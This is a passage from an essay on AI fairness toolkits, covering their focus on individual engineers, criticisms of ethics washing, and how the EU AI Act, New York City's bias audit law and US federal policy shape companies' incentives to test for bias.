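Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, think the problem starts with how toolkits describe the work. They analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates for variety and signs of real use. They define "toolkit" broadly, so not all 27 are code.

"Seeing Like a Toolkit" argues that toolkits reflect assumptions about who will do the work and what it involves. The toolkits in its sample often present fairness as a social problem and recommend involving many kinds of people, but most of the help they offer is technical and aimed at an individual engineer or data scientist. With few exceptions, they don't explain how to bring in people from outside the technical team, or what to do when a manager says no.

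The data scientist whose team shipped the tutoring model unchanged is in this position. Using Fairlearn couldn't get her ten minutes in the meeting or the right to delay the release. Wong and colleagues want toolkits to treat such work as collective action, so that it doesn't depend on one employee's persistence.

The paper examines only the toolkits themselves, so it can show what they leave out but not what happens to the people who use them. A team might get advice on office politics elsewhere. Mim's summary of the paper makes the stronger claim that the toolkits usually uphold existing power relations and hinder ethical progress. To establish that, a researcher would have to follow companies that use toolkits and companies that don't.

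A harsher criticism is ethics washing, in which a company publishes principles and tools to look responsible without changing its products. The 2026 review cites studies in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. This surely happens, but it is hard to prove in a particular case, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both release a free toolkit. They would differ in whether a bad result ever delays or changes a product. Microsoft's withdrawal of its facial-analysis features is evidence against the criticism in that case. The companies' annual reports provide little evidence either way.

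The main reply to these criticisms is that shared tools make it much less work to start. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners widely praise the toolkits for this, because teams previously had to build everything themselves. This helps most the people Wong and colleagues are concerned about, such as a volunteer whose one free evening is enough time to run an existing library but not to write one.

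Quantitative evidence can also help practitioners persuade colleagues. Holstein's interviewees wanted it to convince teammates that a problem existed, and one said that having a hundred examples of a failure would make it much easier to get enough colleagues to accept the problem and solve it. One of Rakova's interviewees built support by sending screenshots of bad results to key people in the company. A toolkit can therefore help someone without formal authority persuade those who have it, if they are willing to listen. But it doesn't reduce the cost of fixing the problem. Collecting recordings from more Scottish speakers costs the same whether the team found the gap with Fairlearn or a spreadsheet.

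### How the law changes the calculation

Legal risk can persuade managers when fairness alone doesn't. Rakova's interviewees said that legal compliance and the fear of bad publicity could push their employers to act. Some would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use regulation to win support, and that this works especially well in companies with an established legal or compliance department. A law can have this effect before it applies, because companies hire people and write policies to prepare for it.

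The studies of finance, human resources and healthcare suggest that law is better at producing procedures than competence. Deng and colleagues compare this with legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Employers set up personnel departments and formal procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even when the underlying practices hadn't changed. A company could treat a fairness toolkit the same way, by running it before each release and filing the output.

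Privacy law can also make fairness testing harder, since it is one reason teams don't have demographic data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education. The article also allows suppliers to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and they follow a list of safeguards. This could remove one of the obstacles that Madaio's participants described. But teams still have to make the hardest choices themselves, because the Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups.

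A proposed delay to parts of the EU AI Act has somewhat weakened the incentive to use these resources. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Managers who had budgeted for fairness work because of the deadline then had a reason to spend the money on something else.

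American policies have created opposing incentives. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's disparate impact ratio relative to the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 satisfies it by publishing the figure, though rejected applicants might then use that figure in a discrimination claim.

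The federal government has moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover practices that disadvantage one group even if nobody intended it. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. An executive order can't repeal the anti-discrimination statutes, so job applicants can still sue under them.

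A company's lawyers could therefore give its engineers different advice depending on where it sells. New York City requires the bias audit for hiring software, so the engineers have reason to find any gap before the auditor does. In a state with no such rule, a cautious lawyer might worry that a recorded gap would mainly help someone suing the company, and advise against running the test unless the company is prepared to fix what it finds.
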